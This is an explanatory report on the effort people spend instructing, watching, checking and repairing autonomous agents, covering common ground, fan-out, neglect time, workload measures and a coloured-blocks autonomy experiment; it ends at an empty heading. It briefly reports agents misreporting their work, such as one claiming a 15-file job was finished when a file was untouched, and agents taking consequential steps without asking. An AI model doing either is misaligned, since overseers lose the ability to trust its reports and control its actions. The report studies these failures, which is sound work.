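# Human effort and coordination cost in working with autonomous agents, with and without collaborative capabilities

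## The work that remains when an agent does the task

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that pursues a goal someone has given it and chooses many of the steps itself. Examples include robots that search damaged buildings, driverless taxis, the flight computers of airliners, and programs that use large language models to write software or book travel. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines software agents as systems that plan and act on their own towards a user's goals, using tools and interacting with their surroundings. It leaves out programs that only complete a line of code while the programmer types.

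A person who hands a job to an agent usually still has to put in some effort. Part of it is task cost, the effort of doing some of the work herself. The rest is coordination cost, the effort of working with the agent: instructing it, watching it, answering its questions, checking its results and repairing what went wrong. Suppose someone asks an agent to arrange a conference trip. If she has to buy the train ticket herself because the agent cannot log in to the railway's site, that is task cost. Telling the agent her budget, reading through the hotels it proposes and noticing that it has booked the wrong week are all coordination cost.

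An agent saves a person effort only when T + C is smaller than D, where T is the task cost with the agent, C is the coordination cost, and D is the effort of doing the job by hand. Measuring these quantities takes clocks, questionnaires and some care. An agent can bring T close to zero and still save no effort if C is large enough. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), which collected 163,487 Reddit posts about agents, opens with a user who supervised most of what an agent did because it strayed so often from the request. The process took several times longer than doing the job alone.

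The two costs can be hard to tell apart. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, separate task work from its overhead in much the same way, then ask which part of dancing a waltz is the task and which is the teamwork. It is similarly hard to classify the work of a programmer who rewrites an agent's faulty function by hand. If the fault came from a misunderstanding, it makes sense to count the rewriting as repair, since a better understanding would have made it unnecessary.

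### Five kinds of coordination work

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced programmers use their usual coding agents for about forty minutes each on tasks from their own projects. The programmers then drew their supervision as a diagram. To instruct the agent, they set out goals, constraints and criteria for success, and many revised these several times, often with the agent's help, before letting it start. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, and likewise found that oversight begins early, when developers configure the agent and plan with it, and continues as they monitor it live and review its work afterwards.

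Watching means reading the agent's reasoning and its changes to files as they appear, and stopping it when something looks wrong. People can skip this, and the programmers whom Park and colleagues observed wanted a separate name, "waiting", for the stretches when they left the agent running and planned the next job or put on YouTube. Skipping it adds work later, because a plan never captures everything its writer intended. One participant explained that the agent fills the gaps by guessing, and that the guesses become visible only at review. Checking therefore means running the tests, then trying the feature by hand, then perhaps reading the code. Repair follows, either through another prompt or by hand when a change would take longer to explain than to make.

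This scheme has no separate stage for answering the agent's questions. That happens mostly during planning, when some developers have the agent question them. But for an agent that halts until a person replies, answering may be the largest part of the person's work.

How the effort divides among the five is harder to say. In a sample of Reddit threads about coding agents, Park and colleagues marked 1,114 passages on supervision, of which 366 concerned review, 204 planning and only 73 monitoring. They had picked threads rich in such passages, and the counts show what developers discuss rather than how much time they spend on each activity. Review probably comes up often because serious failures can be hard to notice. When Mittal and colleagues gave 73 experienced users short scenarios of agents going wrong, the failures that users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to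 notice. One Reddit user had an agent report that it had finished a job across 15 files, then later found that it had left one unchanged, which is a reason to check later reports too.

Counting prompts and reviews misses part of the coordination cost. Klein and colleagues also include the time one partner loses waiting for another, the work that goes in the wrong direction before everyone learns of a change, and the extra difficulty of diagnosing a fault that several parts could have caused.

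### Common ground and the price of building it

A good deal of this effort goes into making sure that the person and the agent mean the same thing. Psychologists who study conversation use the term "common ground" for the knowledge and assumptions that two partners share and know they share. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how people build it. In one of its recorded examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. Alan had not succeeded in asking his question until both of them believed that Barbara had understood it.

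Clark and Brennan call this process grounding, and it stops when both partners believe they have understood each other well enough for current purposes. How sure they need to be depends on the purpose, so a caller repeats a telephone number back digit by digit but does not do this with gossip. People also look for positive evidence of understanding, such as a nod or a relevant reply, and do not just rely on the absence of a complaint.

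All of this takes effort, which Clark and Brennan divide into eleven costs. The speaker bears the costs of formulating and producing a message, and the listener bears those of receiving and understanding it. They share the other seven, which include delays, faults and repairs. Reducing one cost can increase another, and the tradeoff depends on the medium. Face to face, a long pause is awkward and a correction is easy, so people start talking before they have the sentence ready and let the listener help. In a letter or an email nobody notices the pause, but a misunderstanding may take several messages to clear up, so writers put more effort into formulation. In conversation, at least, partners try to keep their combined effort low, which can mean a rough message from one and a quick question from the other.

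Instructions to an agent that works alone for an hour are like a letter. The person can revise them before sending and the agent can reread them, but if the agent never asks questions, an ambiguity surfaces only in the finished work. By Clark and Brennan's reasoning, people should therefore put more effort into the instructions up front, and Park and colleagues found that they do. Developers list what the agent must not touch, define in advance what counts as done, and report that a precise enough plan lets the agent finish the whole job in one pass. Those reports come from enthusiasts, and nobody timed the planning.

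The principle of shared effort also assumes that both partners contribute. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reviews research in which AI models ask for clarification less often than people do, which leaves the person to repair more of the misunderstandings. People are also less likely to repair a misunderstanding when they believe their partner is an AI. Poelitz and colleagues doubt that a model shares common ground with a person just because it picks up their terms, since it could repeat the words without sharing a plan. They look for evidence of common ground in successful joint action, which is also the more useful standard for someone choosing an agent.

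### What partners owe each other

Gary Klein, Paul Feltovich, Jeffrey Bradshaw and David Woods extended this analysis from conversation to teamwork in general, and then to machines. In their account, a joint activity needs people who intend to work together and whose actions depend on one another. It rests on what they call the Basic Compact, a usually tacit agreement to take part, to bend one's own goals somewhat for the joint ones, to repair common ground when it fails, and to give notice before dropping out. They illustrate this with a convoy. Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, so Alice, who does, agrees to let him follow her. She now has to drive more slowly and pass up short cuts, and neither may leave the convoy without signalling to the other.

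Klein and colleagues say partners in the compact must be able to predict each other, redirect each other when conditions change (which they call directability), and maintain their common ground. Coordination takes less effort when common ground is good, so a relay runner can shout "stick" and say nothing more. Christoffersen and Woods (2002) had already asked for something similar from machines in *How to make automated systems team players*. They wanted people to be able to see what an automated agent is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily. They thought many systems of people and machines worked at all only because the people made up for uncommunicative machines.

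Common ground tends to fail when one person wrongly assumes that another knows something and takes the lack of questions as confirmation. Klein once asked an assistant to send a colleague, Dave, the presentation he had given in Scotland so that Dave could repeat it in Vienna. The assistant sent the slides, but Klein had also meant the handouts for an exercise. Dave didn't ask for the handouts because he didn't know they existed, and Klein took the lack of a request as a sign that all was well. Users may likewise assume that all is well when an agent never asks questions.

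Researchers disagreed from the start about how far any of this applies to machines. The computer scientist William Clancey argued that words like "teamwork" did not suit software, and preferred "assistant". Klein and colleagues kept "teamwork" as a guide for design but conceded that no automation foreseeable at the time could fully enter the compact. They compared its help to that of a five-year-old with the dishes, where the parent stops washing and starts supervising, and may end up no less tired. Agents now follow nuance far better than the software of 2004, which took instructions literally, and the complaints have shifted accordingly. Mittal and colleagues found that between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of reported failures in which an agent departed from its instructions or plan fell from about 31 to 21 percent, while the share involving wasted time and resources, or stopping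 too soon, rose.

### Three collaborative capabilities

Klein and colleagues turned the account into six challenges for people who build automation. A shorter version of the chapter, co-written with Robert Hoffman and published the same year, divides the material into ten. Four of the ten directly concern a person's effort: revealing status and intentions, negotiating goals, managing attention, and controlling the costs of coordination. The first three correspond to abilities an agent can have or lack, and in this report "collaborative capabilities" means those three.

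An agent that can signal its state and needs shows people what it is doing, what it will do next and when it is in trouble. A Waymo robotaxi does some of this. It treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but it may ask a person to confirm before it drives on. Klein and colleagues describe a cockpit computer that lacks this capability. A pilot enters altitude limits for a landing, and air traffic control then switches the flight to the parallel runway. When the pilot enters the change, the computer deletes the limits, and the only sign is that two indications vanish from the display. In a simulator study, 4 of 18 experienced pilots never noticed or understood what had happened, and 12 of the other 14 did so too late to keep within the limits. A human copilot would have kept the limits in mind. Researchers use the term "opacity" for a person's inability to tell what an agent is doing,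 and greater autonomy can increase it.

Goal negotiation means that the agent can state its goals, take part in revising them and accept the revision, especially when circumstances change. The route planners of 2004 could not do this. They offered the fastest route, the shortest, or one that avoided highways, but a traveller could not ask for the least confusing route, because that depends on what the traveller already knows of the area. Some current coding agents come closer. In the threads that Park and colleagues read, one developer drafts a solution, has the agent check it for anything missing, and only then settles the plan.

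The third capability is managing interruptions, which takes judgment about the message and its recipient. Flight controllers at Johnson Space Center used to listen in on a colleague's voice channel before calling, to hear how busy the colleague was. Machines have mostly relied on alarms with fixed thresholds, which designers set too low, making the alarm a nuisance, or too high, making it late. One developer improved on this with a relay that passes messages between two coding agents. It freezes and alerts him only when something odd happens, but it can't detect whether he is busy. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which several coding agents serve one developer and stop to ask about intended behaviour when the answers are already in the project's tests or issue history. Their questions then queue for the same person.

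The remaining challenge, controlling costs, is a constraint on the other three rather than another capability, since every signal, question and proposal takes someone's time to read and answer. Waymo ran into this problem in December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in a day, but according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a spike in their confirmation requests created a backlog, and slow replies left some cars adding to the congestion. Each request may have been sensible on its own. Waymo responded by giving the cars more information about outages so that they could act more decisively.

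Searching for an answer also takes the agent time and may find nothing, but when it succeeds the person is not interrupted. Users complain both when agents ask too little and when they ask too much. Among the 6,623 failures that Mittal and colleagues extracted from Reddit, 276 were cases of an agent taking a consequential step without asking, and 81 were cases of an agent asking when it should have carried on. These counts are a poor guide to how often either error happens, because the ranking of failures on Reddit was unrelated to what the 73 users in the scenario study said they had experienced.

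An agent that negotiates, reports and asks questions may be more pleasant to work with than one that does not, and still take more of a person's effort. Ten minutes spent agreeing on a goal saves time if it prevents an hour of repair, but not if the agent would have guessed the goal correctly. Anyone who claims that a capability saves effort has to compare T + C for the same job with and without it, and count the repairs that turn up after the agent reports that it is done.

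## How to measure the person's effort

The simplest way to measure effort is to time it. An observer or a log records how many minutes the person gives to each kind of coordination work, plus any minutes she spends on the task itself. Take an invented example. A bookkeeper has to match a month's supplier invoices against the payments in her firm's bank account and explain every difference, which takes her 120 minutes by hand. She then gives the job to an agent that has no collaborative capabilities. It cannot discuss the goal with her, report its progress or ask her anything, though she can open its working file and look. Her time now divides like this:

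| Activity | What the bookkeeper does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing | Points the agent to the files and explains what counts as a match | 10 |
| Watching | Looks in on the working file | 15 |
| Answering | Nothing, since the agent never asks | 0 |
| Checking | Compares the agent's matches with the bank statement | 20 |
| Repairing | Redoes the payments that suppliers took in instalments, which the agent marked as errors | 30 |
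| Total | | 75 |

She does none of the matching except as repair, so T is 0, C is 75 and D is 120, and the agent saves her 45 minutes. The total is enough to decide whether to use this agent, but the breakdown shows where to improve it. Shorter instructions could save her 10 minutes at most, while settling beforehand how to handle instalments could save 30.

In work on testing military systems, Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) similarly argue in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* that mission outcomes alone are not enough to reveal weaknesses in how people and machines work together. They add measures of the interaction, including how a team divides its attention and how workload passes between members. In an office, the bookkeeper might pass work to a colleague by emailing them about an odd payment. The ten minutes the colleague spends on it are part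 of the human effort of using the agent, but they don't appear in the bookkeeper's log.

A log of minutes has other gaps. The bookkeeper watches the agent while doing other work, so someone has to decide whether 15 minutes with its file open in a corner of the screen count as 15 minutes of effort. The log can easily leave out the time she needs to get back into her own work after each look, the time she spends on a wrong match that surfaces at the end of the year, and the afternoon she spent setting the agent up, which she should spread over all the months she uses it. The agent's running time does not belong in the total unless she has to sit and wait for it.

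### How long an agent can run alone

Time measured on one job doesn't generalize easily to another. For a more general measure, roboticists looked at how a person attends to a robot, leaves it to run, and returns when it needs attention. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) define interaction time as the time she can expect to spend bringing the robot to peak performance, and neglect time as the time she can expect to ignore it before its performance drops below a chosen threshold.

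Two of the same researchers had already combined these quantities. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the fraction of her time that one robot takes up the robot attention demand. With IT for interaction time and NT for neglect time, it is

IT / (IT + NT)

Its inverse is fan-out, the number of robots that one person can keep productive:

fan-out = (IT + NT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

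In the formula NT / IT + 1, the ratio is the number of other robots a person can serve while the first one runs alone, and the 1 is the first robot. If an agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, it takes up 2 of every 22 minutes, or about 9 percent of the person's time, and the person could in principle manage 20 / 2 + 1 = 11 such agents. With a single agent, a 110-minute job contains five of these rounds and takes 10 minutes of the person's attention.

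The formula assumes that the agents are alike and independent. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues compare each robot's neglect time with the time the person needs to serve all the others. Suppose that agent A can run alone for 20 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, agent B runs for 6 and needs 3, and agent C runs for 30 and needs 5. Serving A and C takes 7 minutes, which is a minute longer than B can run alone. The person therefore cannot keep all three up to standard, even though she would be busy for less than three-quarters of the time.

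A large fan-out can reflect a low performance threshold or slow robots. A person who insists on better performance has to return to each robot sooner, so two fan-outs are comparable only for the same standard of work. Olsen and Goodrich also point out that a designer can lengthen a robot's neglect time just by slowing it down. Olsen and Wood saw this effect in a simulated maze search in *Fan-out* (2004), where the simplest type of robot had a fan-out of 2.54 at the lowest speed and 0.89 at three times that speed. The person could keep more of the slow robots moving, but each covered less ground.

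### Estimating time that nobody can see

Interaction time is hard to record because so much of it is spent thinking. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which robot to help, working out its situation, planning what it should do and turning the plan into commands. Only the last step necessarily involves the controls, and even there they think physical effort is rarely the main part, because the person first has to translate what she wants into inputs the robot accepts. A log of keystrokes will therefore understate the effort, probably more so for a language-model agent, where a person may read for half an hour before typing a one-line approval.

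Crandall and colleagues got around part of the problem by forcing people to look away from the robot. Forty students guided a simulated robot through mazes, and whenever they finished with it, the program locked them out for a set period while they drove a second robot or did two-digit sums. The researchers measured the robot's progress during and after these periods to get one curve for how its performance decays and another for how quickly a person restores it. After 30 seconds alone, a robot following a list of waypoints was still working at about 40 percent of its capacity, while one that needed a joystick or an instruction at every junction had stopped or nearly stopped.

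The researchers then used curves like these to predict how fast 24 other people would complete a search with three robots. The predictions were mostly close, but people were much faster than predicted in complicated mazes when the robots needed frequent instructions. Any robot could collect any target, so people parked the robots in different areas and moved whichever one was closest to each new target. The formula doesn't account for people finding better ways to organise the work.

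Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without a person, by giving a robot a random goal and timing it until it got stuck. The results were consistently too high, because real users stepped in when they saw a dead end coming, and gave the robots short, safe goals when they didn't trust them. So Olsen and Wood instead timed the stretch from a command until the robot stopped making progress or received another command. They also measured fan-out directly by giving each person 18 robots, far more than anyone could use, and counting how many were moving on average.

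Eight people raced for prize money with three types of robot. Fan-out was 1.46 for robots that stopped at any obstacle, 2.94 for robots that bounced off obstacles, and 5.11 for robots that planned a route around them. Dividing the average active time by the fan-out gives an estimate of the effort per interaction without measuring the user's thinking directly. The estimate was about 3 for all three types, as expected if effort depends on the controls, which were the same throughout. On a smaller screen, which forced people to scroll, the estimate rose by between 25 and 46 percent.

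This is a good way to compare two interfaces, but only if participants try. In earlier sessions, some paid participants just waited for the time to run out, and fan-out was much lower until the researchers introduced the races. Fan-out also depended heavily on the difficulty of the maze, and the planning robots reached 9.09 when there were fewer obstacles. A fan-out figure therefore means very little without the task and conditions under which it was measured.

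### Agents that wait

The basic formula assumes that the person attends to an agent the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected it for waiting. An agent may wait because she is busy with another one, or because she has not noticed that it is in trouble. With WT for these waits, the formula becomes

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

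In the example above, 3 minutes of waiting per episode reduce the fan-out from 11 to 20 / (2 + 3) + 1 = 5.

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits in a simulation where 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four unmanned aircraft on a bombing mission. The aircraft flew their routes on their own, and people replanned when threats or targets changed. Waits in a queue averaged 35 seconds, while waits caused by trouble the person had not noticed averaged 264 seconds. Including the waits cut the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 percent, depending on how much the software helped. The cut was 36 percent for the most automated version, which armed and fired the weapons unless the person objected within 30 seconds.

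One version of the software predicted busy periods and suggested schedule changes, but people became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The finding that unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting in both easy and hard sessions is more convincing, and an agent that can signal its state should shorten that part of the wait.

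The corrected formula also has a weakness, because the waiting time depends on the number of agents. The queue will be longer with eight aircraft than with four, so a wait measured at one team size is a poor predictor of the wait at another. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit, not a forecast.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) returns to the trouble that Olsen and Wood had with trust. It argues that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can manage by itself with how long the person thinks it can, and it measures the two separately. The robot's ability sets the maximum fan-out, and the less accurate the person's estimate of that ability, the further actual fan-out falls below the maximum. In the study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots a person could manage.

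In the example, someone who goes back every 6 minutes to an agent that could run for 20 can manage only 6 / 2 + 1 = 4 agents, instead of the 11 that the agent's ability would allow. She may be wasting her effort, or she may have good reason to doubt the agent. Improving the agent will not help her until she also trusts it to run longer.

*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) extended the model to people who command agents in groups and tested it in three experiments. Group commands let one person handle a larger team, but they make it harder for her to see what each agent is doing and to redirect it. Fan-out alone would measure the increase in team size and miss these losses.

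These measures need care when applied to software agents, because the agents' failures can be hard to see. A robot that runs into a wall visibly stops, but a coding agent that has misread its instructions keeps producing code at full speed, and its performance may have fallen below the acceptable level an hour before anyone notices. The only observable neglect time is then how long the person waits before checking, which measures the person's caution more than the agent's ability.

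### Agents that have to keep in step

Fan-out also fails as a measure when agents depend on each other. If two robots have to push the same box and a person neglects one to attend to the other, the box will turn. The need to keep the robots together limits her, even if each can move well by itself.

Coordination demand measures this. It is the share of an agent's neglect time that the person must spend on other agents to keep their joint work in step:

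coordination demand = ΣOT / ΣNT

Here OT, for occupied time, is the time she spends on the other agents for the sake of this one, and the sums run over all the episodes in a session. OT excludes her free time and the time she spends on unrelated agents. If an agent can run alone for 20 minutes but she has to spend 5 of them adjusting its partner, the demand is 0.25. The demand ranges from 0, when the agents need no synchronising, to 1, when synchronising them leaves her no free time.

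An experiment tested whether the measure behaves as it should. Fourteen people, all new to controlling robots, used two simulated robots to push a box along a corridor. Each person did three eight-minute runs, in varying order. In one, they steered two identical robots directly. In another, they could also give the same robots waypoints, which are destinations a robot drives to by itself. In the third, they could again use waypoints, but one robot was a less capable model with three wheels instead of four. Participants were asked to play a simple matching game beside the controls whenever the robots didn't need their attention.

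Nobody managed to play the game while steering the robots directly, and the coordination demand was 1 for both robots. Demand fell with waypoints because people could start both robots at once and then look away. For example, one person's demand for a robot was 0.23. Demand was higher for unlike robots than for identical ones, since uneven pushes turned the box and required more corrections. The difference from the identical pair was statistically significant for the stronger robot and fell slightly short of significance for the weaker one.

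The researchers were surprised to find no significant difference in demand between the two unlike robots. Five of the 14 people even showed a higher demand for the weaker robot, contrary to the researchers' expectations. People had dealt with the mismatch in different ways. Some gave both robots new waypoints every time, some gave the faster robot shorter paths, and others gave both the same path and kept returning to the one that lagged.

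Coordination demand depends on the person's habits as well as the agents. It can be low because the agents coordinate well or because the person has given up on one of them. A person who spends little time synchronising agents may also be following a bad plan, which is one reason why researchers who later used the measure in simulated search and rescue also counted the victims people found. Still, it isolates the effort of coordinating agents, which neither fan-out nor total time can show. For example, two coding agents may each work unattended for an hour, but if one changes a file format that the other relies on, somebody has to tell the other agent.

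### How demanding the work feels

Two jobs can each take the bookkeeper 75 minutes, but one can be much more mentally demanding. Researchers call the mental demand a person experiences "workload" and usually measure it by questionnaire. The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which *Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR* (2023) describes as a popular tool for controlled experiments with people. After a job, the bookkeeper rates it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well she thinks she did. The ratings are then combined into a single score. In the original version, she first compares the six scales in pairs to show which mattered most.

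The questionnaire is easy to give and measures strain that timing the work would miss. But a single score at the end doesn't show whether the strain came from watching the agent or from fixing its work, and people use the scales differently. The questionnaire works best when the same people do comparable jobs with both agents and fill it in right after each job. The performance scale can mislead, because a bookkeeper will think she did well if the agent has hidden its mistakes.

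The other method is to give the person a second task. The better she does on it, the less attention the agent is taking from her. Olsen and Goodrich recommend this method because free time is otherwise hard to observe, and they suggest tasks such as mental arithmetic, reading email and sorting objects.

*Teamwork-Centered Autonomy for Extended Human-Agent Interaction in Space Applications*, by Bradshaw, Acquisti and colleagues (2004), proposed the same method for evaluating agents that would plan and work alongside astronauts, which was to load operators artificially and see how their performance on the real job changed. Bradshaw and colleagues assumed that a well-designed system minimises interaction time and maximises neglect time. That goal is reasonable for a system that mostly runs by itself, but it can mislead for a collaborative agent, because a question that adds a minute of interaction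 may save ten minutes of repair.

*Plan or not* (2014) uses this method. People directed a remote robot in a search-and-rescue task and solved puzzles in the time left over. Each wrong answer lost them half a question's marks, to discourage guessing. Whether the robot could plan for itself made a significant difference to the accuracy of the puzzle answers, the time people had for the puzzles and the share of their time that the robot took. The fan-out was 2.30 for the robot that could plan and 1.66 for the one that could not. By the formula above, the planning robot took about 43 percent of a person's time and the other about 60 percent.

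A second task can distort the measurement because people may neglect the robot to do well at the puzzles, so an experimenter has to score the main job too. It is also impractical in some workplaces, such as a busy accounts office where the bookkeeper can't be interrupted. The lowest possible workload is not always the best. According to Cummings and Mitchell, several studies found that operators do markedly worse once they are busy more than 70 percent of the time, but a person with too little to do gets bored and complacent and loses track of events. A lower workload is therefore not a saving if the person misses more failures.

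### What the conversation costs

People direct language-model agents largely by writing and reading, and both leave a record. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, used that record to estimate the cost of a working session and compare it with the quality of the result. Their cost measure is

C = user tokens + 0.5 × agent tokens

A session's effort is the number of tokens the user writes plus half the number the agent writes, since people read faster than they write. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. The user's tokens stand for the effort of formulating messages, and the agent's tokens stand for the effort of reading and understanding the replies. These are two of the costs that Clark and Brennan described. If a user writes 200 tokens and the agent writes 1,000, the total is 700. Repairing misunderstandings has no separate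 term because each correction adds tokens.

This C is a count of text, so it is only a proxy for the coordination cost in T + C. The bookkeeper could spend her 20 minutes of checking without typing, and C would reflect only the length of the agent's report. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that it omits attention, frustration and the work of judging whether an answer is right.

They define the productivity of a session as

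z(Q) − z(C)

where Q is the quality of the finished product. The function z converts a value into the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the average for that task. This puts quality, which runs from 1 to 5, on the same footing as a cost that may run to tens of thousands of tokens. A travel plan that is one standard deviation better than average, and half a standard deviation cheaper, scores 1.5. The score ranks sessions against each other, but it has no term for doing the job by hand. Every session in a set could take longer than working alone, and half of them might still come out as productive.

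The data came from two sources. Collaborative Gym, a test environment in which people and agents share documents and tools, supplied 184 sessions that ended in a finished product. Users planned trips, analysed tables or wrote related-work sections of research papers with agents built on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which much stronger models have since replaced. In 42 new sessions, university students used GPT-5.1 to form a hypothesis about a large set of chatbot conversations, test it and submit a chart. A language model graded all the products against written criteria. Two of the researchers also graded a sample by hand, and their scores correlated with the model's at 0.68 for the Collaborative Gym tasks and 0.74 for the charts.

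#### The same quality at seventy times the cost

Sessions that produced travel plans with the highest quality rating used between 854 and 60,324 tokens, a difference of about 70 times. The other tasks showed similarly wide spreads. Recording only the quality of the plan would have made these sessions look equal. The automatic grader does not explain the spread, which remained when the researchers grouped sessions by the users' own ratings of the outcome.

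It is less clear how much of the difference was effort. One of the highest-cost sessions may have involved a harder trip, since standardising by task does not adjust for the individual request. Much of the cost may also come from text that the user skimmed. When Imai and colleagues recalculated productivity for the Collaborative Gym sessions from the agent's tokens alone, the ranking of sessions hardly changed (correlation 0.96), so their cost measure mostly reflects how much the agent wrote. They also tried several other versions, including user tokens alone, the number of turns, and agent tokens weighted at up to twice the value of user tokens. The rankings always correlated at 0.70 or more, which suggests that the main results don't depend on the factor of one half, but none of the versions measured time.

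#### More talk helps some tasks

The researchers then asked whether sessions that took more of the person's effort produced better work. They used rank correlations, which run from −1, where more effort always goes with worse work, to +1, where it always goes with better work.

| Task | Correlation between quality and cost |
|---|---|
| Writing about related work | +0.55 |
| Travel planning | +0.27 |
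| Analysing tables | −0.13 |
| Making a chart | −0.48 |

Imai and colleagues conclude that penalizing all long conversations would be a mistake. A survey of research may well improve as the writer and agent go back and forth, while a long session about a chart may be a sign of debugging or of a hypothesis that kept changing. However, the short conversations may not have caused the better charts, because students who already knew some statistics could have both needed fewer messages and produced better charts.

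#### What users noticed

If people felt the cost of a session, they should rate a high-cost session lower than a low-cost one of equal quality. Imai and colleagues tested six ratings for this pattern and found it reliably only in satisfaction among Collaborative Gym users, which fell as cost rose (correlation −0.24). Four other ratings, including how good people thought the outcome was and how fast the work seemed, showed no reliable relation to cost. The sixth, confidence, rose with cost among students making charts (+0.41), even though the higher-cost charts were no better. Perhaps people take their own effort as evidence that the result is sound.

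Users' ratings of the outcome were also almost unrelated to the grader's quality scores, with a correlation of only 0.14. This counts against the ratings as a measure of quality, but it also raises some doubt about the grader. Its criteria for a travel plan reward named hotels, restaurants and flight numbers, and a traveller may have cared about something else. Either way, a company will not find out how much work a new agent takes to use by asking its staff whether they like it.

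#### Who does the clarifying

The researchers compared the most productive quarter of sessions with the least productive quarter, 59 of each. They had a language model label every message with categories such as repair and probing (asking a question to clarify or redirect). The agent probed in 44 percent of its turns in productive sessions and 27 percent in unproductive ones. In roughly the first third of a session, it probed in 48 and 31 percent of its turns, respectively. Users in productive sessions mostly confirmed what the agent proposed. Users in unproductive sessions made more repairs, 0.83 per session against 0.22, and did more of the probing themselves.

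Session length accounts for part of this pattern, which Imai and colleagues read as a shift of the clarifying work from the user to the agent. Productive sessions by definition take little effort, so they tend to be short, and nearly everything happens less often in a short session. Agents probed 1.81 times per session in both groups, and the percentages differ because the productive sessions had fewer turns. Users sent twice as many follow-up messages in the unproductive sessions, which is about what the extra length would produce, but repairs almost quadrupled, which length alone does not explain.

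The findings are also correlational. An agent may ask good questions early because the request is clear, and a muddled request could lead to both poor questions and repeated repair. The study did not vary the agent's behavior while keeping the task and user the same. Imai and colleagues suggest doing this next, by prompting or training agents to clarify early and testing whether users then have less to repair.

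## What more autonomy saves and costs when the agent cannot coordinate

The most direct way to cut the time a person spends on an agent is to let the agent make more decisions itself. The person then gives fewer commands and can leave the agent running for longer. The US Department of Defense reasoned this way in a roadmap that promised greater autonomy for its unmanned systems. In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) quote the roadmap as conventional wisdom, then test the idea on an agent that is good at its job but cannot coordinate with the person working beside it.

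*Coactive Design*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, distinguishes two meanings of "autonomy". Self-sufficiency is how well an agent can do a job without help, and self-directedness is how freely it may do the job without asking. Giving an agent more freedom than its ability justifies invites too much trust, while giving it too little wastes a person's time on commands. The experiment tried to exclude both problems so that any remaining trouble would come from poor coordination.

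### An experiment with coloured blocks

In the game, Blocks World for Teams, coloured blocks are scattered at random across nine rooms, and the team must deliver blocks to a drop zone in a given order of colours. A person and a software agent each steer a figure that fetches blocks. They cannot see each other and see only the blocks in their current room. Twenty-four students at Delft University of Technology practised until they were proficient, then played once with each of four versions of the agent.

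| Level | What the person commands | What the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single actions, such as going to a room or picking up a block | Nothing |
| 2 | Combined actions, such as going to a room and entering it | Nothing, but it carries out several steps per command |
| 3 | Finding or delivering a colour | Which rooms to search |
| 4 | Achieving the goal | Everything, including which colour to fetch next |

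The agent followed the strategy that the researchers had seen people use most often, remembered perfectly where it had been and never made a mistake. It told the person only when it had finished a task, not which blocks it had passed on the way or, at the highest level of autonomy, which one it was carrying.

Participants ranked the four versions of the agent by how demanding they were to work with, and this burden fell clearly as autonomy rose, as did the number of commands participants gave. But participants also ranked the agent as more opaque at each step towards full autonomy, meaning they were less aware of what it was doing and would do next. Both trends were highly significant on the Friedman test, which compares rankings, with statistics of 34.2 for burden and 49.7 for opacity against a significance threshold of 7.8.

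Johnson and colleagues expected these two effects to compete, so that teams would do best somewhere short of full autonomy. Average completion times did improve with autonomy up to a point and then get worse, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Times varied by about 160 seconds from run to run, while a duplicated errand added perhaps 30 seconds. The researchers also note that the fourth version was not the fastest for 83 percent of participants (20 of 24). If there were no real difference between the four versions, the expected figure would be 75 percent (18 of 24).

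The errors are more informative. The agent blocked the person from entering a room far more often at the fourth level than at any other. The two also spent time holding blocks of the same colour, which made one of their trips useless, and this happened almost only at the fourth level. The design partly explains this, since the agent could choose a block without the person's knowledge only at that level. Teams lost 10 blocks in 96 runs, which is too few to support firm conclusions. Five were lost at the fourth level and 3 at the first, where people were in effect steering two figures at once.

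The agent was also idle much less at the higher levels, yet teams finished no sooner and visited about as many rooms. Fifteen participants (63 percent) thought the team had performed best at the third level, and only four (17 percent) chose the fourth, where the agent was busiest. Their reasons for preferring the third included "predictable", "automatic, but still have control", and its low burden, although the fourth needed fewer commands. Perhaps keeping track of a silent agent is also a burden, which a count of commands does not capture.

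The study shows that people can give fewer commands without finishing the job any faster, and that an agent that does its own work perfectly can still get in its partner's way. It cannot show that better coordination would have solved the problem, because all four versions of the agent communicated equally little. Testing that would require a fifth version, as autonomous as the fourth but able to report which block it was carrying. The completion times also don't prove that autonomy has no effect on speed, since a study with 24 participants and noisy results could easily miss a moderate effect.

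The fourth agent could have delivered every block by itself after one command, but the experiment required the person to keep playing. Its findings therefore apply when a person and an agent work through the same list at the same time, not when someone saves effort by leaving the whole job to the agent.

### What people tell each other anyway

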